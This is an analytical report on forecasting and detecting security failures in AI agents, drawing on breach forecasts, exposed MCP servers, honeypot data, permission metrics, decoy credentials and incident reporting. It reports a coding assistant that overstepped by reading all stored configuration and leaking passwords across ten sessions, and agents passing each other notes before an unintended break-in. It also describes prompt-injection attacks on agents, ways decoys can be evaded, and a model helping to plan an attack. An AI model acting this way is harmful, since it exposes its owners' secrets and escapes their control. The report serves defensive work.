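Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, has published several forecasts about agents, all still unresolved in early December 2026. Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back to AI* (2024), published on 4 December, reported one of the earliest. In that version, a quarter of companies' breaches would be traced to the abuse of AI agents by outsiders or malicious insiders by 2028.

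On 1 June 2026, Gartner (2026) kept the percentage and target year of its 2024 forecast but changed the event. It now predicts that 25% of breaches "will vector through agent-based attack surfaces" because of poor machine identities and a lack of context-aware policy controls. A breach in which an attacker steals an agent's credential could count under both versions. A breach in which an agent leaks files by mistake would not count under the 2024 wording, because it involves no abuse.

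Neither version makes clear whether "by 2028" means the start or the end of that year, which breaches make up the total, or who does the tracing. The choice of investigator could decide the outcome, since investigators could blame the same theft on the agent or on poor access control.

Gartner (2026) published a forecast on 9 April that is easier to check because it has a baseline. It predicts that 25% of companies' generative AI applications will have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. Somebody could repeat the 2025 measurement, provided that "minor" is defined the same way. The implied increase in incidents is also smaller than it sounds. If incidents occurred at random and at the same average rate in all applications, that average would only have to rise from about 2.4 a year to 3.4.

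On 17 March, Gartner (2026) forecast that half of companies' incident response "efforts" will focus on incidents involving custom-built AI applications by 2028. This forecast is much harder to settle because "efforts" could mean hours, money or number of cases. One huge incident could decide the result if efforts are measured in hours or money, but not if they are measured in cases.

### Forrester's breach and dismissals

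The research firm Forrester's forecast covers only 2026. Its *Predictions 2026* states that an agentic AI deployment "will cause a public breach and lead to employee dismissals". Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester* (2025) describes the event more precisely, as a publicly disclosed data breach. SecurityBrief's *Forrester forecasts agentic AI breaches & quantum spending surge by 2026* (2025), dated 2 October 2025, reports that Forrester expected the *first* such breach. That would be a different question, because a breach in 2025 would make the answer no.

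The forecast has a clear deadline but combines two events. If the breach had a 90% chance and dismissals followed 30% of such breaches, the combined probability would be 27%. Readers who find the breach obvious may not notice how much requiring dismissals as well lowers the odds.

The OpenAI agent's break-in at the Australian government portal had probably fulfilled the first half of Forrester's forecast by early December 2026. A strict judge might object that Forrester meant a company's agent exposing that company's own data. It is unclear whether anyone lost a job over the break-in, and companies seldom announce or explain such dismissals. The forecast is therefore at most half met, with a few weeks left.

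### Willison's "Challenger disaster"

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, has repeatedly predicted a major prompt injection attack. In an interview on the podcast Screaming in the Cloud, which he linked to in August 2025, he said he was "very confident" that there would be a major breach within six months (Willison, 2025). He had not yet seen anyone use prompt injection in earnest, and he said this was because few people had connected agents to anything valuable enough to attract criminals.

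The best-known version, dated 6 January 2026, appears in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (Willison, 2026): "I think we're due a Challenger disaster with respect to coding agent security". The worst case would be a worm that infects programmers' computers by prompt injection and adds itself to the packages they publish. Willison conceded in the same piece that a similar prediction had failed every six months. That April, Lenny's Newsletter still listed an AI Challenger disaster as likely among the points from an interview with Willison.

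The January prediction had a deadline but no test for what would count as a disaster. Willison (2026) supplied one only in September, in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, which described the disaster as hijacked coding agents causing real economic damage and said it "hasn't really played out". Under a looser test, the break-in at Hugging Face might have counted, though *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) treats it as an accident. On 29 November, Willison (2026) published an index to a new interview with an entry called "The Challenger disaster that didn't happen: prompt injection". The predicted disaster almost certainly didn't happen, although the year had a month left.

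Willison gave no probabilities, so nobody can score his forecast. If "very confident" meant an 80% chance of a disaster within six months, the implied rate would be 3.2 disasters a year, and the chance of none in the 16 months from August 2025 to December 2026 would be about 1%. At a rate of one every two years, that chance would be about 51%. Sixteen months without a disaster is therefore strong evidence against the first rate but almost no evidence against the second.

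The rate may also have changed during those months. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) endorsed security researcher Johann Rehberger's argument that organisations which get away with ignoring safety rules come to treat that as normal. If so, a year with few visible failures could lead people to give agents more access, raising the risk for the next year. But defences may also have improved. In *Coding is solved—now what do we do?*, Rachitsky (2026) reports that Willison now thinks prompt injection may be solved, after long believing that was impossible.

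## Warning signs that outsiders can measure

A forecaster who waits for failures learns slowly, because even at the expected rate, only about 22 of the insurer's 100 credentials would surface in the first year. A leading indicator could reveal a change sooner. Outsiders can already count the agent servers open to the internet, record how many strangers probe them, and check how well a company maintains its other systems.

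### What makes a warning useful

An indicator is useful if it changes before failures occur, predicts them in data not used to build it, and leaves time to act. The number of breach notices doesn't help because it changes only after failures. A formula that fits last year's breaches proves little until it has predicted this year's, since anyone who tries enough measurements will find some that match the past by chance. A signal that appears an hour before an attack is useless to an owner who needs a week to replace a credential.

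Even a good indicator can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose an insurer scores 1,000 companies, of which 50 (5%) will have a breach next year. The score flags 90% of the companies that will fail and wrongly flags 10% of the others. That makes 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so only 32% of the warnings are correct. In general, if a share *p* of companies will fail, the score catches a share *d* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

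share of warnings that are correct = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a warning sign flags 90% of the companies that will have a failure and 10% of those that won't. If 5% of companies will fail, 32% of the warnings are correct. If only 1% will fail, 8% are correct. In the 5% case, catching every failure would raise the share of correct warnings only to 34%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% would raise it to 70%.

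A warning that is right 32% of the time can still be useful. A flagged company is about six times as likely to fail as the average one, and only five of the 860 unflagged companies will fail. A warning may therefore justify an audit, but it is a poor reason to cancel a policy.

### Predicting breaches from outside

The best published evidence that outside measurements predict breaches is more than ten years old. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015) took 258 measurements of each organisation's network without its cooperation. Five were signs of poor management, such as the share of website certificates that browsers do not trust. Most of the others tracked how many of the organisation's internet addresses were on public blacklists for sending spam, hosting phishing pages or scanning other networks.

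The team combined these measurements in a random forest, a model that pools the results of many decision trees. The data covered organisations named in more than 1,000 incident reports from August 2013 onwards, along with randomly chosen organisations that had no reported incident. The team trained the model on roughly the earlier half of the reports and tested it on the later half, so the test measured how well it predicted later incidents. The model correctly flagged 90% of the organisations that had incidents and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. At another setting, those rates were 88% and 4%, which would make 54% of the warnings correct in the insurer's example. These forecasts looked one month ahead, but forecasts up to a year ahead were about as accurate, which leaves plenty of time to act.

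But the real base rate was far below 5%. The team divided the internet into 2.9 million organisations, and only about 0.04% of them were reported victims. At that rate, with a false alarm rate of 10%, roughly one flagged organisation in 300 would appear in the incident reports. The true share of victims was surely higher, because many organisations never report a breach. Liu and colleagues also warn against judging the model by its 90% overall accuracy, since a model that never gave a warning would be right more than 99% of the time.

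According to the paper, the model would also have flagged four of the five largest breaches of 2014. But a slightly different threshold would have changed that count, which weakens the evidence. Home Depot scored exactly 0.85, the example threshold, and Target scored 0.84.

The length and frequency of an organisation's bad periods predicted breaches better than their severity did. Liu and colleagues suggest that an organisation's habits change more slowly than the threats it faces. Outsiders can't see whether a company has given an agent an over-broad credential, but a company that takes months to clean up infected computers may also take months to narrow such a credential. This remains a guess until somebody tests it on companies whose agents have known weaknesses.

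The method also had trouble with shared networks. When hackers defaced the website of Mansfield, Ohio, the team had to use measurements from the whole network of the city's hosting company. Many small businesses now share networks too, because they run everything on a cloud provider. *Scoring the Unscorables* (Sarabi, Karir and Liu, 2025) therefore uses the technologies visible on a company's website, such as its publishing software, payment services and security tools. The team collected this information for more than 95% of the sites they tried, and the paper reports highly accurate predictions. Scanning the shop's website this way might reveal that it uses a support chatbot, but not what the chatbot's credential can access.

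### What insurance claims add

Insurers have a better record of failures than the press does, because a company must report a loss to be paid for it. Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) compared more than 1,000 claims with outside security assessments of 62,000 companies. The fifth of companies that ranked worst on the scan data alone were 3.17 times as likely to make a claim as the fifth that ranked best. Adding facts such as revenue, industry and country raised the ratio to 6.93.

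Those ratios are large, but even if every claim had come from the worst fifth of companies, about nine in ten companies in that fifth would have made no claim. The scans were much better at identifying the worst companies than at ranking the rest. Companies with excellent defences made about as many claims as those with good defences.

Revenue was the strongest single predictor, followed by the number of internet addresses a company had. Both help an insurer decide whom to charge more, but neither is much of a warning sign, because a large company was just as large in the years without an incident. How quickly a company installed security updates is more promising, since it can slow down before a breach. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) found that data on individual firms helped predict whether a firm would have an incident, but that predicting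 how many it would have remained difficult.

A common weakness is a poor indicator even when attackers often use it. According to Claims Journal (2025), more than 65% of businesses applying to the insurer Coalition had a login page exposed to the internet. If 5% of applicants went on to have a breach, and all of those had an exposed page, a warning based on the page would still be correct less than 8% of the time. Stolen credentials and software flaws may be better indicators, since 47% of Coalition's ransomware claims began with stolen credentials and 29% with software flaws.

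Changes in insurers' terms might also be a warning sign, because insurers learn of many losses before the public does. But insurers mostly adjust premiums in response to claims they have already received, and they can change the terms of an annual policy only once a year. A new question on the application form, such as what an agent's credentials can access, would probably appear before a higher premium.

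### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each published software flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of security response teams, publishes new scores daily.

*Introducing EPSS v4*, by Empirical Security, the firm that maintains the model, compares the version released in March 2025 with the common rule of repairing every flaw scored at least 7 out of 10 for severity.

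| | Severity of 7 or more | EPSS version 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all flaws to repair | 50.7% | 6% |
| Share of exploited flaws caught | 74.6% | About the same |
| Share of repairs that address an exploited flaw | 6% | 47% |

These figures count any exploitation in the following month, including attacks on flaws that criminals have used for years. Continued use of a flaw is easier to predict than its first use.

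*Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) reports a harder test, which left out flaws already in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The test selected the top 5% of flaws by EPSS score 30 days after each flaw's publication, then counted how many of the flaws that CISA listed over the next 180 days were among them. For flaws published from mid-March to December 2025, EPSS caught 16 of 40, severity scores caught five, and a random 5% would have caught two. For the first quarter of 2026, EPSS caught three of 11 and severity scores caught four, but 11 cases are too few to show which is better.

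EPSS was therefore far better than chance in 2025, but it missed most of the flaws that mattered. Fewer than 1% of the flaws it selected entered the catalogue within the 180 days. Some of its warnings came early enough to help. One flaw published on 19 December 2025 scored 0.035 after a week and 0.638 after 30 days, and CISA listed it 52 days later.

Version 5 of EPSS replaced version 4 on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security, which sells support for EPSS, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that version 5 scores 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above harmless ones, compared with 0.514 for version 4 and about 0.025 for guessing. Nobody could yet have repeated the harder test on version 5, because its scores are less than 180 days old.

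EPSS scores and CISA's catalogue can lag behind attacks, as happened with a recent flaw in the LiteLLM gateway that let strangers use its MCP connections without a valid key. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that LiteLLM's developers released a fix in April and that Wiz saw attackers exploit the flaw on its decoys on 7 July, a day before the flaw was officially published. EPSS covers only published flaws, so this one had no score that day. Later in July, CraftedSignal's *LiteLLM MCP Authentication Bypass via OAuth2 Passthrough Fallback* (2026) gave the EPSS score as 0.52% and noted that the flaw was not in CISA's catalogue. CISA added it on 2 September, eight weeks after the first attack Wiz saw.

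The contents of a catalogue also depend on who keeps it. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counts 1,513 flaws in CISA's catalogue and 4,599 in the one kept by VulnCheck, a private company that draws on more sources. Only one flaw in the study's data had entered CISA's catalogue on a Sunday, so the listing dates probably reflect the agency's working week as well as attackers' activity. A new entry for an agent product is good evidence that attackers have found a use for it, but no catalogue covers private mistakes like the shop's over-broad credential.

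### Counting exposed servers

Scans can detect some private mistakes if they are visible from the internet. MCP servers are good candidates for scanning because the protocol does not require a password, and a server that accepts connections without one will list its tools to anyone who connects.

*Exposing the Unseen* (Goldberg, July 2025) reports that the security firm Knostic found 1,862 exposed MCP servers. The team searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, with more than 100 filters. The team then checked 119 of the servers by hand, and all of them listed their tools without requiring a password.

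Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 such services as of 28 April 2026. By 6 May, the company's count had passed 21,000.

Censys had begun collecting the data only on 24 April, and its scanners were still finding servers that had been there all along, so these numbers don't form a growth curve. If the increase over those eight days were real growth, the number of servers would be doubling every 11 days.

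The jump from Knostic's count of 1,862 in July to Censys's count of 12,520 in April is no more reliable, because the two companies used different methods. Knostic filtered another company's records, while Censys built its own probe, which completed the opening exchange of the protocol with each server. Censys also counted services rather than machines, and its 12,520 services ran on 8,758 internet addresses, one of which had 177. The number of exposed servers very probably did grow between July and April, since far more people were using MCP, but nobody can calculate the rate from these figures.

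An exposed server is not necessarily a weakness. Some provide weather or news to the public, and Censys thinks one that appeared to leak a company's keys was probably a honeypot. Others look much riskier, including about 90 that advertised tools for running commands on the machine and 1,056 services that offered direct access to databases. Neither company tried to use the tools, so some may not have worked or may have blocked unauthorized users.

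A better count looks for one specific weakness among a known number of systems. Expert Insights reports such a count by Wiz, which scanned 3,074 public LiteLLM gateways in February 2026. Of these, 294 (9.6%) accepted the default key printed in LiteLLM's documentation, including 191 that required no key at all. Attackers look for this mistake. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports that most of the attack traffic the lab captured used no key or a default one.

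Wiz would have to repeat its scan to show whether the share is rising. Monthly scans using the same method would show whether owners are becoming more careful, and could also record when each open gateway first appeared and when it closed. That would supply the start dates that are missing for almost every agent failure so far.

### When attackers took notice

Exposure matters more once attackers are looking for exposed systems. Honeypots can detect when that happens, and activity on those for agent tools went from low to high in less than a year.

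In November 2025, GreyNoise described an experiment with three kinds of decoy MCP server. One was open to everybody, one required a key, and one posed as a developer's machine whose key had leaked. Strangers found every decoy within days, but they treated the decoys like any other machines on the internet, and none tried an attack specific to MCP. The result is more believable because GreyNoise sells threat data and blocking tools, so it had little to gain from reporting no such attacks.

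By July 2026, strangers were scanning specifically for MCP servers. Santander Pelaez (2026), in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, examined 14 days of logs from a small web server that ran no MCP software. Correctly formed MCP opening messages had come from 49 addresses. Some may have come from researchers, because Censys had been sending similar messages since April. But scanners had also looked for files in which AI coding assistants store credentials, which a researcher counting servers would not need.

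Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* (August 2026) describes sustained exploitation of LiteLLM's MCP functions on the firm's decoys, often to install cryptocurrency-mining software. Attackers also sent text to other agent tools, apparently to make an agent run a command and report back. Wiz inferred this from activity on the decoys and did not capture the text.

Attackers also broke into real companies' systems. On 26 August, Microsoft described break-ins at three AI systems, including a LiteLLM gateway from which the intruder stole credentials. Microsoft thought the intruder had probably used the same MCP flaw that Wiz saw attackers target.

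| Date | Source | Evidence | Business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | GreyNoise | Decoys found within days; no MCP-specific attacks | Threat data and blocking tools |
| July 2026 | Santander Pelaez | MCP probes from 49 addresses in 14 days | Writes for SANS, which sells training |
| August 2026 | Wiz | Sustained attacks on decoys over 90 days | Cloud security |
| August 2026 | Microsoft | Break-ins at three real AI systems | Software and security products |

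CISA added the LiteLLM flaw behind those attacks to its catalogue in June 2026, so attackers had begun to exploit MCP functions by then. If they really had not started by November 2025, the first attacks came 12 to 19 months after Anthropic published the protocol and four to 11 months after Knostic's count.

The later limit is more certain than the earlier one because GreyNoise's decoys imitated ordinary MCP servers, while the 2026 attacks used flaws in LiteLLM. The decoys might therefore have missed similar attacks in 2025. The change may also be due more to LiteLLM's popularity and the keys it stores than to new interest in MCP.

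Still, organisations apparently had at least a few months when outsiders could see the exposed servers but attackers were not yet exploiting them. Servers exposed more recently have no such delay. Suppose attackers ignored a technology for its first ten months, then began attacking each exposed server at random, twice a year on average. A server exposed from the start would go 16 months on average before its first attack, while one exposed after the tenth month would go only six. A forecaster who measured the lag on servers exposed in 2025 would therefore overestimate it for those exposed in 2026.

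Probing may have given advance notice of attacks on MCP servers. GreyNoise was already recording more searches for these servers in November 2025, before it had seen any attacks. But that is only one case, and strangers probe for many technologies that they may never attack. To test the signal, researchers could go through several years of honeypot data, list every technology for which probing rose sharply, and count how many came under attack within a year.

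## Warning signs inside organisations and reports of near misses

The shop's own records would reveal its over-broad credential, which no outside scan would detect. The database lists everything the credential permits, and the agent's logs show how the agent has used it. An organisation can calculate several warning signs from such records. There is little evidence that these signs predict failures, and much of it comes from companies that sell products meant to address the problem.

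### Permissions nobody uses

The share of unused permissions is the number of permissions an agent has not used in the past 90 days, divided by the total number its credentials allow. If the agent's credential can read and change each of the 40 tables in the shop's database, it grants 80 permissions. If the agent has only read one table in that time, 79 of the 80 permissions, or about 99%, are unused.

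Unused permissions are so common that counting all of them can't separate risky agents from safe ones. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis in which users and programs on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more access than they needed. It would probably work better to count only the unused permissions that could do serious damage, such as those to change payments or delete records. The 90-day window for measuring use also needs adjusting for an agent that does some of its work only once a year.

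A rise in the number of tools or permissions an agent has should cause concern if nobody has given it a new task. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), almost all programs that connect agents to MCP servers turn on new tools automatically. If a server update adds a tool for deleting code repositories, the agent can use it immediately, and the agent's owner may never learn that the tool was added. *MCP-38* (2026) describes a slower version of this problem, in which new features bring new permissions that nobody removes when the features are retired.

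Saved approvals should also be counted. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets developers approve an action permanently by choosing "don't ask again", and it saves these approvals in a file on the developer's computer. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 credentials in such files in public repositories, and another 1,160 in places such as old versions of the code and transcripts of chats with agents.

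The best evidence linking excess access to failures is Teleport's *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), which polled 205 security leaders. Its main result, given in Digitalisation World's *AI holds more privileged access than human counterparts*, is that 76% of organisations whose AI systems had too much access reported incidents, compared with 17% of those that gave each system only the access it needed.

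Teleport sells access controls, and its survey shows only a correlation. The same people reported both the access and the incidents, and organisations often learn from an incident that a system had too much access. Heavy use of AI could also cause both the excess access and the incidents. In the survey, 72% of organisations that were confident in their AI deployments had incidents, compared with 33% of the rest, possibly because confident organisations run more agents. A better study would measure unused permissions in January and count incidents over the following year.

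### Agents missing from the inventory

An organisation can estimate how many agents it has overlooked by comparing its inventory with a list from another source, such as its bills for AI models. If the bills point to 50 agents and the inventory includes only 40 of them, it is missing about 20%. The true share is higher if some agents are on neither list, for instance because employees run them on personal accounts. A rising share of missing agents should cause concern, as should a growing number of agents without a named owner.

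Tenable's *The hidden cost of AI speed* shows how common forgotten access is. The security firm found that 37% of accounts belonging to programs rather than people were inactive, as were 70% of the roles that customers had set up for agents on Amazon's Bedrock service. There seems to be no published evidence that organisations with poor inventories have more agent failures, but the Optus breach, which went through an unused subdomain, is a reason to suspect they do.

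### Old credentials and late patches

A credential's age should count from the day it was first issued. Microsoft's exposed storage token, renewed in October 2021, would have looked new that month if renewal had reset its age.

The median age of all credentials can mislead in a growing organisation. If the number of agents doubles every six months and nobody ever replaces a credential, half of the credentials will always be less than six months old, so the median age will not rise. It is safer to track how many are older than a fixed limit, such as 90 days, and to investigate when that number rises.

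Nobody has established a link between a credential's age and failures. Teleport connects incident rates with static credentials, which stay the same until somebody changes them, but a static credential can be new or old. If the discovery rate stayed constant, age would make no difference, but the risk would grow if people kept copying the credential into new places.

Time to patch is the number of days between the release of a security fix for an agent's components and its installation. The median has to include fixes that are not yet installed, because leaving them out makes patching look faster than it is. Suppose a company should have installed 20 fixes and has installed 12. The median for those 12 is roughly the time it took to install the fastest six, while the median for all 20 is roughly the time it took to install ten. A lengthening median, or a server open to the internet that has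 gone months without an available fix, should cause concern.

Counting vulnerable components would be less useful than tracking how long they go unpatched, since Tenable found that 86% of organisations had at least one outside package with a critical vulnerability. The evidence on patching delay is indirect. Liu and colleagues found that long and frequent bad periods on an organisation's network predicted breaches, but they did not study agents. The JADEPUFFER attacker used a flaw whose fix had been available for more than a year, which shows that a late patch can matter but not how often it does.

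### Actions outside the usual pattern

One indicator is the number of an agent's actions per 1,000 that involve a tool, data source or destination it has not used in, say, the past 30 days. A sudden increase deserves attention, as does the first use of a permission that had been idle for months.

Several failures began with such a signal. Facebook noticed unusual activity 11 days before it recognised an attack, and an OpenAI team saw agents leaving notes for each other about seven weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. But these cases are known because they ended badly, so they don't show how often unusual actions lead to nothing. If an agent performs 10,000 actions a day and one in 1,000 is new, flagging every new action would produce ten alerts a day, nearly all harmless.

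Replacing the model also changes the pattern. The organisation then has to choose between too many alerts and a few weeks of weak monitoring while it learns what is normal, just when the new model may be introducing new weaknesses.

### Planting flaws to estimate how many remain

None of these measures shows how many weaknesses are still hidden. Seeded-flaw testing can provide an estimate. Suppose an organisation plants 20 harmless flaws in its agents, such as a credential that opens a table of invented customers, and asks reviewers who don't know about them to look for problems. The reviewers find 12 of the planted flaws and 30 real ones. Since they found 60% of the planted flaws, they presumably found about 60% of the real ones:

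real flaws = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

About 20 real flaws therefore remain.

The estimate assumes that planted and real flaws are equally easy to find. But people tend to plant the kinds of flaw they already know, which reviewers also know to look for. If the reviewers found 60% of the planted flaws but only 30% of the real ones, the 30 real flaws they found imply 100 in total, so 70 remain. If the planted flaws were unusually well hidden and the reviewers found 90% of the real ones, only about three remain.

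The estimate also depends on luck. Finding 12 of 20 planted flaws is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%, which would leave between 7 and 53 real flaws undiscovered. Planting 100 flaws and finding 60 would narrow that range to between 13 and 30.

Leverett and colleagues describe an alternative that needs no planted flaws. One team looks for flaws without repairing them, and a second team searches independently. The Lincoln index uses the overlap between their findings to estimate the total number of flaws, including those both teams missed. If the teams find 25 and 24 flaws, with 15 in common, the estimated total is 25 × 24 / 15 = 40.

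This method underestimates the number of flaws when some are much harder to find than others. Suppose there are 40 easy flaws, each of which a team has an 80% chance of finding, and 60 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. Two teams will each find about 38 flaws, with about 26 in common, so the estimated total is about 55. Between them the teams will have found about 50, so they would believe that about five remained when the real number was about 50.

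Leverett and colleagues also warn that such an estimate applies to code that stays the same, and is less useful if developers add flaws faster than they fix them. Estimates for an agent that gets new tools every week have the same problem.

An organisation can also leave the planted flaws in place and record when its routine checks find each one. The start date of each lag is then known exactly, which was not true of any of the ten agent cases. If the checks find six of the 20 flaws within three months, the discovery rate is −ln(0.7) / 0.25, or about 1.4 a year, and the mean lag is about eight months. This estimate covers only discovery by the organisation's own defenders, and it again depends on the planted flaws being typical.

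### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a key that no legitimate program or person would use, so any attempt to use it means someone has read something they should not have. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, tested the idea for the security firm Dragos by hiding decoys in about two million prompts sent to AI services.

According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), Dragos sent out canary prompts between July and November 2026. Each contained its own decoys, so Dragos could trace every use of a decoy to a single prompt. It found that attackers were stealing data from three companies that host AI models, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft was in mid-July. In the largest, attackers stole a couple of hundred keys that Dragos had sent to one provider in late October, and tried some of them within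 hours.

Some decoys take weeks to work. Dragos sent one prompt containing a secret link, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link 24 days later. An attacker may also copy a decoy key and never try it, so an unused key doesn't prove that nobody has broken in.

Decoys reveal misuse but not the weakness that made it possible, so they can shorten only the dwell time. A decoy among the shop's customer records could have shortened the 214-day lag by at most 14 days, and only if the attacker had accessed it immediately. The reduction could be much larger in espionage cases, where intruders typically go unnoticed for months.

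Decoys cost little to set up. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, lists a free tool that places decoy Amazon credentials in companies' automated software build systems. Zeltser's *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* describes adding a fake MCP server to an agent's configuration file, where an intruder looking for other systems to enter may find it. The owner's agent reads the same file and would set off the alarm in every session, so the owner has to tell the agent to ignore the decoy. Because of that instruction, the decoy probably can't catch an attacker who takes over the agent by prompt injection.

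Attackers who use AI may learn to avoid decoys. Tracebit, a company that makes decoys, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to help guide an attack on a set of cloud resources. The model reversed its judgement when reminded that some of them might be decoys. This was an informal test of one model. Suspicion of decoys could also help defenders if it made attackers hesitate to use real credentials.

### Ten sessions of leaked passwords

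A near miss can give the same information as a failure without the damage. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* describes a near miss that researchers created on purpose. They found that some files coding agents read contained package names nobody had registered. They registered a few of the names, as a criminal could have, and uploaded harmless packages that reported back when a machine ran them. The first report came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen followed.

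People can also ignore such warnings repeatedly. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reports on a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the settings stored on the computer and exposed live passwords. It repeatedly read entire configuration files in this way across ten sessions, despite earlier warnings. Udinmwen attributes this to agents' lack of institutional memory. An agent may start every session with no memory of earlier warnings, so somebody has to turn each warning into a lasting change, such as removing the agent's access to the passwords.

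A manager who saw no thefts after the first nine sessions would have been wrong to conclude that the exposures were harmless. If each exposure had a 10% chance of leading to a theft, an organisation would get through ten of them unharmed about 35% of the time.

Experiments suggest that people often treat near misses as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to judge the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses took more risks than people who did not. Later work by the same researchers and Cronin found that people become more careful when a near miss is described as a disaster that almost happened rather than one that the system withstood. Writing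 "only an expired key stopped the attacker" in a report is therefore probably better than writing "the attacker did not get in".

It is less clear whether near misses predict accidents. Heinrich, a safety expert at an insurance company, claimed in 1931 that for every serious injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers long used this ratio as if reducing small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion, but that follows only if both have the same causes. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) tested this assumption on British railway incidents and found that only 3 of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency between near misses, damage and injuries. Near misses on the railways were therefore a good guide to the causes of accidents, though the number of near misses is not necessarily a good forecast of the number of accidents.

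The number of reported near misses would be especially hard to interpret for agents, because it rises when staff become more willing to report. Few near misses become public. In the registry by Kumar and colleagues, only five of the 92 failures that involved no attacker caused no harm. Harmless failures are presumably far more common than that, so nearly all of them must go unreported outside the organisations where they happen.

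### What a report should contain

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to propose what a report on a security incident involving an agent should record.

| Part of the report | Proposed fields |
| --- | --- |
| What the agent did | Messages, reasoning, data read and written, origin of that data, autonomy allowed and autonomy exercised |
| What it could do | Tools available and tools used, effects on the operating system, identity, authentication tokens, limits of trust, who delegated the task |
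| How its parts worked together | Planned and actual arrangement of agents, messages between them, protocols |

Recording both what was possible and what happened would help explain cases like the shop's, because the difference between the two would point to the credential. But no field records when the weakness began, so even complete reports might not show the lag. Reports should include that date and the dates of the first trigger, the discovery and the disclosure.

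Aviation has the best-known voluntary reporting scheme. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and removed details that would identify the people who sent them. The reports can explain how a dangerous situation arose, and several from different airports can reveal a hazard that nobody had recognised. They cannot be used to measure how common a hazard is. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA warns against using them to estimate the total number of events or a stable trend.

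### Duties in Europe and promises in Paris

In the EU, the duty to report serious incidents with high-risk AI systems applies from 2 August 2026, according to Pustozerova and colleagues. Other requirements for these systems, including logging, have been postponed until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have safety rules, such as machinery. Companies may therefore have to report incidents before they have to keep the records that would explain them. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office. The shop's support agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the shop would have nothing to report under these rules.

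On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The call sets no deadlines, so a signatory could share an alert a year after an incident without breaking it.

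### Whether sharing is worth the risk

Shared reports can greatly shorten the lag, as OpenAI's announcement did when it prompted Anthropic's search. They can help even when most discoveries go unreported, if many organisations use the same component. In the earlier example of 100 companies with the same flawed MCP server, the flaw surfaced after 15 days on average if every discovery was shared. If only one discovery in ten led to a report, the wait would be about 150 days, compared with about four years for a company on its own. Shared reports help less with a mistake particular to one company, because the others learn what to look for but still have to search their own systems.

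Companies have reasons not to report incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues point to the Biological Weapons Convention, where fear of revealing trade secrets can lead to under-reporting. They also warn that somebody might attack a company to force it to disclose confidential information in its report. Combining many reports into statistics may not protect this information, because a competitor who submits carefully designed reports might work out what the others contained.

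One suggestion is to replace free text with categories broad enough that several reports fall into each. This protects the reporter but hides the unusual combinations of tools that make agent failures hard to foresee. European aviation law shows that a duty to report need not deter people from reporting. It combines mandatory and voluntary reports, removes names and avoids punishing people for honest mistakes.

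A report about an unrepaired weakness could also help attackers. Attackers were already trying to exploit the PHP flaws before the emergency fixes came out. It would be safer to tell the affected organisations first, in confidence, and publish the details after the repair. Reports of near misses can be published sooner if there is no weakness left to repair.

### Where to start

The table ranks the measures for an organisation that wants to find its weaknesses sooner. The order is a judgement, because nobody appears to have compared the measures directly.

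| Rank | Measure | Possible gain in time | Cost | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Unused permissions | Months or years | Low | One vendor's survey, correlation only |
| 2 | Decoy credentials | Days to months of dwell time | Very low | Revealed thefts at three providers |
| 3 | Agents missing from the inventory | Months or years for forgotten agents | Moderate | No demonstrated link |
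| 4 | Shared incident and near-miss reports | Months or years for shared components | Moderate, with some risk of exposure | A few cases |
| 5 | Unusual actions | Days to weeks | High, because of false alarms | Several cases |
| 6 | Time to patch | Unknown | Low | Indirect |
| 7 | Seeded-flaw testing | Little directly | High | Sound arithmetic, doubtful assumption |
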